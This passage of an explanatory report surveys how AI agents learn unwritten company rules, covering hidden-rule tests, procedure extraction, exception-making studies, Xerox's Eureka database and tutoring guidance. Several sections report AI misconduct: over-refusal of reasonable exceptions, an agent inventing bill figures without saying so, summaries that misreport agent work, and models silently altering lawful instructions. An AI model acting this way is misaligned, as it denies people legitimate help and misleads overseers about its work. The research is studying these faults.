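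Their test uses invented tables so that models can't rely on prior knowledge of ServiceNow. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, scored 38 to 42 per cent at predicting database changes when they had the relevant rules, and about 10 per cent when they didn't. The researchers also trained three smaller models on thousands of recorded changes from other simulated companies, but this helped little. Without the rules, these models scored 10 to 12 per cent, compared with 7 to 10 before training.

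Without seeing the rules, the same four general-purpose models scored 29 to 41 per cent on the prediction tasks from World of Workflows. These scores are higher than those Gupta and colleagues reported, but much of the difference must come from how the two teams ran the test rather than from better models, because Gemini 3 Pro scored 22 per cent in Gupta and colleagues' study and 36 per cent in this one.

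Reading the rules has limits too. Models that were given the rules still scored about 40 per cent, which means they had trouble following a chain from one rule to the next. An agent also needs permission to read the rules and has to find the few that matter among thousands.

### Learning the rules by experiment

An agent can also discover a rule by changing something and watching what happens. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, published a method of this kind in October 2026 and tried it on World of Workflows. It leaves the language model itself unchanged and adds software around it:

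1. A program checks each proposed action against the company's policies, and can block it or ask for more information.
2. A ledger stores the current state of the task, together with any hidden rules that the agent has learned.
3. After each practice task, a language model looks for signs of an unknown rule, such as a value that differs from what the agent entered, and proposes an explanation.
4. Another agent tests the explanation on new records in a separate copy of the system. Only rules that pass go into the ledger.

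One practice task involved entering a server worth $10,500. The system accepted it, but the task's automatic checker reported a stored cost of $12,575. Because the checker stopped at its first error, it reported nothing about five cheaper assets in the same task. The model therefore guessed that the system raised costs above $10,000. To test this, the second agent entered servers at $9,000 and $10,000 and found stored costs of $10,850 and $12,000. That ruled out the threshold and suggested a formula:

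$$\text{stored cost} = 1.15 \times \text{entered cost} + 500$$

Further trials with other amounts and equipment gave the same result. The agent also found that a correction made after the entry stayed in place. A search for the program that made the change found nothing, so reading the rules would not have helped in this case.

The rule matters because a company policy restricts transfers of assets worth more than $10,000. Under the rule, a $9,000 server becomes subject to that policy as soon as somebody enters it.

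Gao and colleagues tested the method on 20 tasks kept out of the practice set. The table shows the percentage of these that each model completed without a breach, including correct refusals of impossible tasks. MemoHarness, a rival method, learns from past attempts but does not run experiments to test hidden rules.

| Model | Agent alone | With MemoHarness | With tested rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35 | 50 | 65 |
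| Kimi-K3 | 20 | 65 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35 | 65 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25 | 75 | 80 |

Newer models appear to do better unaided (first column) than the 2 to 8 per cent in the original study, though they were tested on fewer tasks. The gain from learning is large for every model. The lead over MemoHarness is only one to three tasks out of 20, with a single run each, so it could be luck.

Removing parts of the finished system gives better evidence that the rules themselves help. GLM-5.3-Flash fell from 75 to 40 per cent when the researchers removed the learned rules, but by only five points when they removed the policy checks. A policy check can't do much good if it relies on a clearance level that has changed without the agent's knowledge. The researchers also compared the 54 rules in the four models' ledgers with the real ones. They judged 49 fully correct and the other five partly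 correct, usually because a condition was too broad or too narrow.

A company would find this harder. The agents practised on variations of the same ten kinds of task that they later faced, could look into the system's database while learning, and had a checker that flagged wrong results. In an office, somebody has to notice that a server costs $2,075 more than it should. The company also needs a copy of its system where mistakes do no harm.

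An agent can learn what a rule does by experimenting, but not why the rule exists. Gao and colleagues' agent noted that it should restore the original cost when a task asks for that amount, which was correct for the test. In a real company, an accountant might have added the 15 per cent and the $500 to cover tax and delivery. An agent that "corrected" every entry would then undo the accountant's work, and someone would have to tell it that.

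Companies also change their rules. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) set up a ServiceNow system with 25 hidden rules and an agent that learned them by editing records and could also read the rule definitions while learning. With three different language models, the agent recovered 14 to 17 of the 20 rules that its notation could express. The researchers then altered one rule, added another and switched off a third, without announcing the changes. All three models picked up the altered rule and the new one, but none dropped the retired rule, which had calculated the total price of an order line. A retired rule doesn't produce an unexpected value as an altered one does, so an agent has to be looking for the old effect to notice that it has stopped.

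Mishra and colleagues also point out that the audit log shows that a field changed but not which rule changed it, and that it has no entry for a newly created record. They had to write their own copy of the rules, outside ServiceNow, to find out which rule had caused each change.

### Procedures written from recordings

Software doesn't contain the rules that clerks follow themselves, so a company has to get them from the clerks or from recordings of their work. *WONDERBREAD* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models of the time could turn such recordings into written procedures. Thirteen people recorded 2,928 demonstrations of 598 tasks on copies of four websites, including an online shop's administration pages. The average task took eight steps and 37 seconds. Each demonstration came with a video, a log of clicks and keystrokes, and a step-by-step guide written by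 the person who recorded it.

GPT-4 did best. The table shows how its procedures compared with the human guides, depending on what it had to work from:

| Material | Share of the guide's steps that GPT-4 included | Share of GPT-4's steps that were in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| The goal only | 59% | 48% |
| Goal and screenshots | 79% | 69% |
| Goal, screenshots and action log | 88% | 80% |

More than half of the steps could be guessed from a one-sentence goal. Even with everything available, GPT-4 left out 12 per cent of the steps, or about one in an average guide of eight. It also added about two steps that the guide didn't have. Many of these were reasonable, such as going to the administration page when the recording had already started there.

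Models were much worse at using a procedure to check somebody's work. GPT-4 could usually judge whether a recording reached its goal, scoring 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. It scored 0.27 at judging whether the person had followed the written steps exactly. When models ranked several guides to the same task by quality, their rankings agreed with human rankings little more than expected by chance.

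These models are long out of date, and newer ones may well omit fewer steps. But a better score would not show that a procedure contained what a newcomer needs. The researchers compared each procedure with a guide to a single successful attempt. They had also removed tasks that were impossible or poorly specified, which excluded many of the situations in which a clerk has to depart from the procedure. For privacy reasons, they had no access to real company data.

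### The same steps with different results

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared recordings of people and agents doing the same 16 tasks, which included analysing data, writing reports and designing a web page. Three experienced freelancers and four agents (ChatGPT Agent, Manus and two versions of OpenHands) did each task, producing 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. Like Meta's software, the recorder saved mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots. A language model then grouped the actions into steps and labelled each step with its goal.

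People and agents shared 83 per cent of their steps, nearly always in the same order, but the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower. A manager who saw only a list of the steps would have learned very little about whose work to trust.

Agents and people differed mostly in how they carried out each step. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design, while people used tools such as Excel and PowerPoint and could see the result as they worked. Skilled people often opened a file halfway through to check it, and reread the instructions. Two of the three people who designed a web page made it work on phones and tablets as well, though nobody had asked them to, while the agents' pages worked only on laptops. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time.

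One task was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. An agent that could not read the bills made up plausible numbers and didn't say so. The researchers later added a description of how a person had done the task to an agent's instructions: open the bills one at a time, record the figures, then combine them. That agent did the task correctly without further training.

A similar description did not help an agent that was stuck looking for its files in a data-analysis task. It probably knew the steps already but couldn't carry one of them out. When a person collected the files first, the agent finished the analysis correctly, and the two together took 68.7 per cent less time than the person alone. These are single demonstrations, so they show that recorded work can help an agent, but not how often it does.

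The recordings of agents were also unreliable because the language model summarising an agent's actions often just repeated the original instruction. An agent might invent the figures for five receipts, and the summary would still describe the step as extracting data from five receipts. Like the lamp shop's "received" box, the summary records what should have happened. A developer who chose training examples by these summaries could teach the next agent to make up figures.

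## Torn shirts and one-cent overruns: whether language models make exceptions

Many of the failures described so far began with missing information. The invoice clone had no record of the telephone calls, and the ServiceNow agents could not see the rules running in the background. But an agent can also have every relevant fact and still apply a rule where the result is absurd. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2026) tested whether language models do this more often than people. It starts from the idea in economics that no contract or policy can cover every situation, so whoever carries it out will sometimes have to use judgement.

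### Ten rules and sixty cases

The researchers wrote ten short scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it, and gave each one six levels of severity, for a total of 60 cases. In one scenario, a shopper is buying flour for a friend's birthday cake. The friend has set a limit of $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. In another, a company accepts returned shirts only in their original condition, but a customer's shirt was already torn when it arrived. The other scenarios concern a university place, a business loan, an executive's telephone calls, an airline ticket, a red light, food stamps, a late essay and a pizza delivery.

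In December 2024, 303 Americans answered the questions through Prolific, the survey website. Each person saw every scenario once, at a random level, so about 50 people judged each case. They chose yes or no and then explained why. The table shows how many would have made the exception in six of the cases:

| Case | Would make the exception |
|---|---|
| Buying flour one cent over the limit | 92.3% |
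| Driving through a red light to reach somebody who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Giving food stamps now to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Accepting the return of a shirt that arrived torn | 72.7% |
| Delivering a pizza 0.01 miles outside the 10-mile area | 59.6% |
| Delivering a pizza 15 miles outside the area | 9.4% |

The researchers asked 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta the same questions, and the models refused most exceptions. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 cases, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. People also became more lenient as the violation shrank, while the models' answers hardly changed. In the shirt scenario, though, Anthropic's models became more lenient and then stricter again as the case for a refund grew stronger.

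### New arguments for the same refusals

The researchers first tried to make the models more flexible by telling them to reason within an ethical theory. The models gave arguments that fit the theory but still mostly refused to make exceptions. When told to judge the flour purchase by its consequences, GPT-4o answered that the friend might be upset about the extra cent. When told to reason about duty, it cited a duty to respect the limit, and when told to reason about virtue, it called the purchase a minor breach of integrity.

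Step-by-step reasoning helped slightly. Averaged across cases, the difference between GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate and the participants' rate fell from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points. The number of cases with a significant difference fell from 60 to 51, but the researchers asked each question only about ten times with this method, compared with 1,000 times without it. A smaller sample makes a real difference harder to detect, which may explain part of the drop in significant cases.

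### Training on decisions, with and without explanations

Fine-tuning changed the answers much more. It continues a finished model's training on a small set of new examples, in this case the participants' answers to one scenario. One set of examples contained only "Yes" or "No". The other added the participant's explanation, for instance that a customer shouldn't have to pay for damage that happened in shipping. The table gives the average gap from the participants' refusal rates, in percentage points:

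| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Decisions alone | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Decisions with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Decisions with explanations, tested on new scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

DiSorbo and colleagues conclude that explanations were critical, but only the GPT-4o results support this. Gemini did slightly better with decisions alone.

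The two GPT-4o averages cover different sets of scenarios because OpenAI's system rejected many of the training sets for apparently breaking its usage policies, without identifying the offending examples. The researchers could train on decisions alone for only four scenarios, with 303 examples each, and with explanations for the same four plus the flour, with 50 examples each. The extra scenario cannot account for the whole improvement, because even if the flour model had matched people perfectly, the other four would have averaged 19.9 points, still well below 29.3. Explanations probably did help GPT-4o, even with a sixth as many examples.

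It is less obvious why the explanations helped. Every participant read the same few sentences as the model, so the scenarios had no hidden context. Training a model to imitate the bare decisions should then make it match the share of people who refused, which is what the researchers measured. The decisions therefore contained enough information, and Gemini learned much of it, but GPT-4o apparently needed richer examples. An answer with its explanation averaged about 18 words, which gives a model more text to learn from than a single word does. The trained model gave its "Yes" or "No" before writing any explanation, so if training on explanations improved its decisions, it must have done so by changing how the model read the scenario.

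### From one scenario to nine others

The researchers compared the trained models with the same people whose answers they had used for training, so a good score on a familiar scenario could mostly reflect memorization. New scenarios are a harder test. A GPT-4o model trained on 50 explained answers about one scenario, such as late essays, had to decide about flour, loans and red lights. Across five such models, the average gap was 23.6 points, a little over half the untrained model's gap.

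The improvement is large, but the starting point was poor. If human refusal rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, a model that decided every case by coin toss would have a gap of 25 points. The researchers therefore checked whether the models had simply become more lenient. They put the six severity levels into every possible order and compared the models' refusal rates with the human rates each time. The match was closest in the true order, so the models had learned to treat serious violations differently from trivial ones.

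Gemini's result looks even better, because its gap was smaller on new scenarios (15.8) than on familiar ones (21.9). This is odd, and averaging may partly explain it. If people refuse 50 per cent of the time, and one model refuses 70 per cent and another 30, each model is wrong by 20 points but their average is exactly right. Gemini was also trained on 303 explained answers per scenario, so only the GPT-4o result shows the effect of training on 50. The paper also reports that Gemini models trained on decisions alone transferred, but it gives transfer figures only for models trained on explanations, so whether training on explanations transfers better is still open.

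### A refund with two possible reasons

For a company with a log of decisions and no reasons, transfer matters most, because the next exception will rarely be identical to the last. In a constructed example, a clerk refunds a €20 shirt that arrived torn, and the log holds only the words "torn, refund approved". The clerk may have thought that the shop was at fault, or that €20 was too little to argue about. The two reasons lead to different decisions in later cases:

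| Later case | If the shop's fault was the reason | If the low price was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer tears a €20 shirt at home | Refuse | Refund |
| A €300 coat arrives torn | Refund | Investigate first |

With many logged refunds of both kinds, it might eventually be possible to tell the reasons apart, but exceptions are rare and some are never logged. A three-word note, "our fault, refund", would make the reason clear. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that remember earlier cases, includes similar mistakes among its customer service risks. An agent may remember full refunds for lost parcels and offer one to a customer who signed for the goods. Or it may treat small refunds as a general way to save money, which invites abuse.

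Explanations could be more useful in an office than they were in the experiment, because there they can also supply facts. A note from Marta at the lamp shop about the late delivery, for example, would have given a developer a fact that the log lacked. Collecting explanations on this scale is also quick. The median participant explained ten decisions in just under 11 minutes, so 50 would take one person about 55 minutes. But office workers may have something to hide, such as a box ticked too early, and the participants did not.

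### A prompt in place of training

Fine-tuning requires examples and some technical skill. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, proposed a cheaper method, which is to give an ordinary model a reusable set of instructions for cases in which a rule conflicts with its purpose:

1. Separate what the user wants to achieve from the stated rule.
2. Decide whether the rule is a hard constraint, for example for safety or legal reasons, or a soft guideline such as a budget.
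3. Compare the harm of following the rule with the harm of breaking it.
4. Decide, and justify the decision.

Khan tried this with GPT-4o on 20 scenarios. In one, a laptop for a new employee cost $1,501.50 and the budget was $1,500. The plain model refused to buy it, as did the model when told to think step by step. With Khan's instructions, the model classed the budget as a guideline and bought the laptop. With these instructions, it gave the answer Khan considered right in 19 scenarios, compared with 16 for the plain model and 15 with step-by-step reasoning.

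The lead over the plain model is only three scenarios, which could be luck. Khan also chose the correct answers without surveying other people. In the one scenario counted as a failure, a user asked a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had marked "yes" as correct, but the model refused, and Khan then argued that refusing was safer and better.

The instructions nevertheless have a plausible advantage over the ethical theories, because they state that exceptions to some rules are allowed, though not which rules. A spending limit may be a rough guide in one department and a condition of a government grant in another. The model has to guess which it is from general knowledge unless somebody who knows the department writes it down.

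### Strict and loose models in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, but tests of newer ones show that they can be both too strict and too lenient. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, to help users get round rules. In most of the 1,290 cases there was a good reason to break the rule, for example because it was unjust or the user had a compelling need. The models declined 75.4 per cent of these requests. Where the rule was valid but the user had a good reason for an exception, they helped only 22.7 per cent of the time.

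The models declined 59.6 per cent of the requests that did not call for dangerous knowledge, often after discussing the argument against the rule. Grok 4 helped much more often, at 58 per cent, but it also helped with a third of the requests to evade fair rules, so it was mainly more permissive. The test is only indirect evidence about office agents, because a shop's own agent applies the shop's rules instead of helping an outsider evade them.

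A test from December 2026 found the opposite fault. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful work orders, such as drafting payment terms or writing a personnel policy. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it in 42.8 per cent of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 29.7 per cent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude models' changes, the model admitted in about three-quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. Such changes are harder for a manager to correct than a refusal, because the manager may never notice them.

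The amount of surrounding text may also matter. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models acting as judges applied a rule more leniently when it appeared in a full set of rules than when it appeared alone. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules. DiSorbo and colleagues gave their models one rule at a time, so they might have bent it more readily if it had been part of a long company handbook.

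Grading can push agents back towards strictness. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-6 Sol's reasons for rejecting customer-service conversations in which the agent had done what the customer asked. In one, the agent made all three requested changes correctly but sent messages and used its tools in the same turn, which the policy forbade. Training an agent on such verdicts would teach it that a small breach of procedure cancels out a good result.

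### What strict rules protect

An exception is not correct just because most survey participants would make it. A welfare counsellor who gave food stamps to a family over the limit might break the law and lose their job, whereas the participants risked nothing by approving. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals may keep closer to policy than laypeople, and that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

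The human answers were also noisy. Participants refused an essay half an hour late more often than one six and a half hours late. Each case had about 50 participants, so the difference is most likely due to chance.

The shirt scenario also leaves out much of a clerk's work because it stipulates that the shirt arrived torn, while a real clerk usually has only the customer's word for it. Suppose a company receives 1,000 such claims a year for $20 shirts, and 50 are false. Accepting them all costs $1,000 in fraud and spares 950 honest customers an argument, which may be worth the money. But an agent that accepts a certain story will probably accept it from everyone, and customers can share the wording online. If false claims rose to 950, they would cost $19,000. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tests service agents against profit-seeking customers, and its instructions for the online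 shop's agent forbid overriding policy or inventing discounts.

Strict rules can also protect customers from unequal treatment. A model that matched the participants' decisions exactly would refuse 27 of every 100 people who returned the same torn shirt, even though nothing distinguished them from the other 73. A fair shop would have to give everyone the same answer, which amounts to writing a better rule.

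*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) shows how much language models' decisions can vary when a policy is unclear. The researchers built 40 return requests around ambiguities in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused", and combined each with ten simulated customers. Four models, including GPT-5, could grant a full or partial refund, refuse, send a replacement or choose another outcome. All four chose the same outcome in only 4.2 per cent of the 400 combinations. When the researchers repeated some of the conversations, the least consistent model chose the same outcome 28.6 per cent of the time and the most consistent 69.5 per cent.

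Two human annotators also disagreed substantially about which outcomes were acceptable, so the models were not simply misreading a clear policy. Outgoing and anxious customers did slightly better relative to the company's interests and agreeable ones slightly worse, and this effect of personality is harder to defend. When the researchers replaced each ambiguity with a definite rule, the models' adherence to policy improved by 0.26 points, apparently on a five-point scale.

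### Asking before deciding

OpenAI tries to guard against both faults in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, says models should use good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to the main passage, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that "privately decides" what somebody really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model should instead point out what the person may have overlooked, ask where necessary, and leave the decision to them.

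Under this guidance, an agent buying flour for $10.01 could send the friend a message. An agent handling the torn shirt would first have to consider what the company meant by "original condition". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that developers direct an application within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the model's work within the developers' limits. A customer's wish for a refund therefore cannot override the shop's policy, but the purpose of the policy may still allow a refund. If the agent still can't tell, it can ask a member of staff, as the invoice agent did when it referred mismatches to a clerk.

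The guidance helps less when nobody is available to answer. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. The experiment with the flour and the shirts cannot show how often a model would ask, because it counted only answers that began with "yes" or "no". GPT-4o did suggest telling the friend about the price, but only after deciding not to buy the flour.

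## Copier technicians and maths tutors: putting expertise into the record

A model can learn from experts' explanations only if the experts can give them, and Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell suggests that they often can't. But two cases suggest that companies can still get some tacit knowledge into a record. In the 1990s, repair technicians at Xerox began writing their discoveries into a database for colleagues around the world. More recently, Cho and colleagues had a language model read what expert maths tutors wrote to pupils and work out the steps behind their replies.

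### Where the repair manual stopped

The anthropologist Julian Orr worked for Xerox and spent 15 years studying the technicians who serviced its photocopiers. His best-known account of them is *Talking about Machines* (1996). In *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, Orr (2000) writes that the company saw the technicians' job as "the directed rote repair of identical broken machines". Orr and Crowfoot (1992) write in *Design by Anecdote* that, officially, a technician only had to know how to use hand tools and read, because the manual would direct everything else.

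The manual did this with decision trees. A technician looked up the machine's error code, ran a test, and then replaced a part or went on to another test. Brand explains in *The Soul of Maintaining a New Machine* that Xerox had adopted this style after the Vietnam War, when fewer recruits arrived with military training and it planned to hire less skilled people. The company soon dropped the hiring plan but kept the manuals. They seldom gave a reason for a step, so a technician whose fault wasn't in the tree had little to work with except the wiring diagrams.

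Brand reprints a story that a technician told colleagues about the Xerox 1075, a copier with four dicorotrons, which are parts that control the electric fields used in copying. A short circuit in a dicorotron used to burn out a circuit board, so Xerox introduced a tougher board. After that, the same short circuit made the machine crash and show error code E053 when it restarted. The manual's instructions for E053 listed several parts to replace, but not the dicorotrons. Sometimes the machine also showed a second code, F066, and the instructions for F066 did lead to the dicorotrons. The technician and a colleague needed four hours to find the fault because they had to keep running the machine until F066 appeared.

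Other faults began with the customer. Orr describes a copier that suddenly began making very faint copies. The technician could not find the cause and changed the toner (the powdered ink) only because there was nothing left to try. The copies improved, which made no sense until a user mentioned refilling the toner bottle. The refill was for a different model, in which all the electric charges are reversed. A decision tree that covers only the machine cannot lead to that answer. According to Brand, about half of the problems came from misuse.

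### Diagnosis by storytelling

When the manual didn't help, technicians told each other stories about similar faults. In *Balancing Act*, Brown and Duguid (2000) describe an afternoon that Orr spent watching two of them work on a new machine that had never run properly. It gave a different error message each time it failed, and following the instructions for each message had not helped. The technician called in a specialist, who was just as puzzled. They ran the machine until it crashed, noted its condition, swapped stories about faults that looked similar, and ran it again. Late in the day they found an explanation that fitted all the messages, and from it they worked out what to repair.

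Each story links symptoms to a cause and so suggests something to check. A technician who has heard the dicorotron story and sees E053 will know to wait for F066. Orr and Crowfoot add that a story includes the circumstances, which help a listener judge how far to apply it. "E053 means a bad dicorotron" would be a poor rule, because many other faults produce the same code. Listeners who get lost can interrupt and ask for more.

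The company's records held almost none of this. On their report forms, technicians entered numbers for the affected areas of the machine, a crude description of the problem and a list of the parts they had used. The dispatch office recorded how many calls they took and closed, and how long they needed. A log like this would show the dicorotron repair as an error code, four hours and one new part, and a manager might well conclude that the technicians were slow.

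Some of the gaps were deliberate. One technician told a researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual because they might suggest he was giving non-standard service. He then produced a private sheet of tips for difficult faults. But most of the missing knowledge had just never been written down. Orr found that technicians had no trouble putting their experience into words for one another.

### How a tip got into Eureka

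Xerox's researchers first tried to help with an expert system, a program that diagnoses faults by applying rules its programmers have written. It covered faults that technicians already knew how to fix. Orr knew of only one real fault that the expert system on the technicians' laptops had ever solved. The technicians needed help with problems that had no standard solution, report two of the developers, Whalen and Bobrow (2011), in *Communal knowledge sharing*. The researchers therefore built Eureka, a database of tips from the technicians themselves, which started in France in 1994. A tip went through four steps:

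1. A technician wrote it in three parts: the problem, its cause and the solution.
2. A local expert on the subject helped to improve it.
3. Technicians and engineers who worked with that type of machine reviewed it. They rejected duplicates and asked specialists to settle any doubts.
4. If they accepted the tip, it went to all technicians under its author's name.

One tip was about a copier that jammed on coated paper and displayed a message that the paper was too narrow. In fact, the sheets were going in crooked because they were too flat or curled the wrong way. The author advised loading them with the curl facing down, "contrary to what we have been taught", and invited questions.

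Xerox offered to pay for tips, but the technicians who helped design the system thought payment would encourage people to send in many poor ones, so they asked for their names on the tips instead. At a meeting in Canada, colleagues gave one tip's author a standing ovation. Credit mattered to people who had gone without it before. Brand mentions a technician who once suggested a better way to install a machine, saw the idea in a company bulletin under somebody else's name, and stopped making suggestions. In France, technicians were at first unwilling to share because the company compared their districts with one another, according to destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips*.

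Even with credit for writing tips, only about 20 per cent of technicians had written anything for Eureka when Orr observed it in Canada, though nearly everyone had found it useful. After years with the same machine, technicians found their own methods unremarkable and had trouble picking out anything worth reporting. Writing for strangers was also harder than making a note in the manual, because a note is already on the right page, while the writer of a tip has to guess how much a distant reader will know.

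One technician told Orr about two recent discoveries enthusiastically and in detail, but lost interest when they discussed writing them up. He supposed he should, for "fifty dollars or something", which suggests that some managers may have paid for tips after all. Another technician, with 21 years' experience, who had worked as an adviser to other technicians, solved an unusual fault and sent in a tip the same evening. The machine had been misreading the customer's originals. He said nobody would have understood the problem without meeting the user and seeing those originals.

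Knowledge about customers mostly stayed out of Eureka. In *Reproducing Knowledge: Xerox and the Story of Knowledge Management*, the information management researcher Andrew Cox (2007) compares accounts of the technicians. He argues that the stories Orr heard were local, spoken and partly about people, while the database held short technical entries that would make sense anywhere. A warning that the accounts department on the third floor reuses oily paper could help a teammate but would be little use to a colleague in Brazil.

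### The savings and who reported them

| Who gave the figure | What Eureka saved |
|---|---|
| Its developers, on a two-month trial in France | About 10% of parts costs and 10% of service time |
| Tom Ruddy, a Xerox manager | The equivalent of 150,000 calls a year, worth $6–8 million |
| Brown and Duguid, in 2000 | $100 million in total |
| Whalen and Bobrow, in 2011 | Over $100 million in 12 years |

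All these figures come from people who worked for Xerox. The French trial is the best evidence, because the researchers compared 40 technicians who had Eureka with 40 similar ones who didn't. But the trial was short, and the technicians with Eureka may have tried harder than usual because the tool was new and researchers were watching.

Ruddy's figure looks like an extrapolation. Xerox had more than a million service calls a month, and Ruddy estimated that technicians used Eureka on about a fifth of them and saved 5 per cent of their time when they did. That saving equals the time spent on at least 120,000 calls a year. At $6–8 million a year, Eureka would have saved $72–96 million in 12 years, which is close to Whalen and Bobrow's total. Brown and Duguid's $100 million is harder to believe, because in 2000 Eureka was six years old and had launched only in 1998 in the United States, where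 Xerox had 10,000 technicians.

The company also had reasons to promote the story. Cox points out that it sold software based on Eureka, and that its public relations agency advised it to use research from the same laboratory to improve its image. But Cox accepts that the system worked and saved money.

Eureka's most famous success has lost details in retelling. In the fullest version, from destinationCRM, a colour copier model kept failing intermittently around the world. A technician in Montreal found that two fuse holders tended to oxidize, which made the voltage waver. Wiping them with alcohol from time to time solved the problem. About a month later, technicians in São Paulo had spent three days on one of these copiers, and Xerox was about to replace it for $40,000, when they found the tip in Eureka. In Brown and Duguid's version, an engineer replaces a defective 50-cent fuse. In TechRepublic's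 *How Xerox got its engineers to use a knowledge management system*, it is a 90-cent part. Anyone who learned the repair from either shorter version would fit a new part and not know to keep cleaning the holders. This is a good reason for Eureka to have a separate field for the cause of a problem.

### Eight steps from 320 tutoring exchanges

Eureka depended on experts noticing what they knew and taking the trouble to write it down. Cho and colleagues tested a method that requires neither. They used an earlier research team's collection of 700 online conversations between maths tutors and pupils in the first five years of school. Each extract ends with a pupil's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. In one, a pupil is told that Mike has four cookies and eats three, and answers that he has ten left. The novice praises the attempt and awards a point. The earlier team had also asked expert tutors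 how they would have replied. In this case, the expert suggests drawing four cookies and erasing the three that Mike eats.

That team had also interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and choose the intention behind it. Each step has a list of options, such as "provide a hint" or "motivate the student".

Cho and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to extract the experts' thinking process from 320 of the exchanges, as many as it could read at once. In a typical result, the model listed eight steps: identify the mistake, acknowledge the pupil's effort, clarify the concept, ask probing questions, give an example, encourage another attempt, check understanding, and end with encouragement. For comparison, the researchers also had the model write steps without seeing any exchanges, and write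 exactly three steps after reading them.

In the first study, GPT-4o itself replied to mistakes in 122 other conversations, with each kind of guidance in turn. In the second, 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths read one kind of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes each. GPT-4o graded all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and in the first study also for how human they sounded. The middle column shows how far each kind of guidance raised GPT-4o's average score. The last shows how far the novices' replies remained below an expert's reply to the same mistake:

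| Guidance | Gain for GPT-4o | Novices' gap from experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Framework from interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Model's steps, no exchanges | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Model's steps from exchanges, limited to three | 0.623 | 0.463 |
| Model's steps from exchanges, no limit | 0.716 | −0.088 |

With the unlimited steps, GPT-4o scored 0.246 points higher than with the interview framework, and the novices' replies scored about as high as the experts'. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between novices and experts runs from −0.784 to 0.607, so the novices may still have been well behind. The evidence that the steps helped novices more than the framework did is stronger, with a difference of 0.517 points between the two groups.

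### A gain in encouragement

Most of that difference came from tone. Novices who used the model's steps scored 0.818 points higher for caring than those who used the interview framework, with no significant difference in usefulness. About 60 per cent of their replies began with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try".

Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi, but acknowledging a pupil's effort is easy to put into words. In the terms used for the lamp shop, this knowledge was closer to unwritten than to unsayable. The experts had even mentioned encouragement in their interviews, and the framework lists it as one option among many. The exchanges could also show how regularly experts do it. Interviews are good for collecting the things an expert might do, while a record of behaviour shows which of them the expert does nearly every time.

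The form of the guidance also mattered. When the model had to condense what it had learned from the same 320 exchanges into three steps, novices did no better than with the interview framework. The framework was a researcher's classification rather than advice for beginners, so some of its disadvantage may come from its format. A fairer test would compare the model's eight steps with eight written by expert tutors.

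Another comparison gave GPT-4o general advice for tutors of any subject, taken from two university websites. Its overall scores with this advice did not differ significantly from its scores with the model's steps. The steps made its replies more useful, by 0.404 and 0.603 points, while the general advice did as well or better on caring. The difference in usefulness is the best sign that the model's steps contained something specific to correcting maths mistakes.

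The grading is also open to doubt, because the experts' replies scored only about 0.04 points higher than those of GPT-4o with no guidance. Either an unguided model from 2024 was already nearly as good as an expert tutor, or the grades miss part of what experts do. To check the grading, eight people with tutoring experience rated a sample of 40 replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall, with a correlation of 0.71, but the correlation was 0.79 for caring and only 0.54 for usefulness. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more.

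The first study's main result held when Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the whole procedure, including the grading. It did not hold with Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, whose steps did worse than the interview framework.

### What a model could learn from repair reports

Even these exchanges often lacked context. The researchers could use only 122 of the 280 conversations set aside for testing, because the others did not contain enough of the original maths problem. They could leave out the rest, but a company also has to deal with its incomplete cases.

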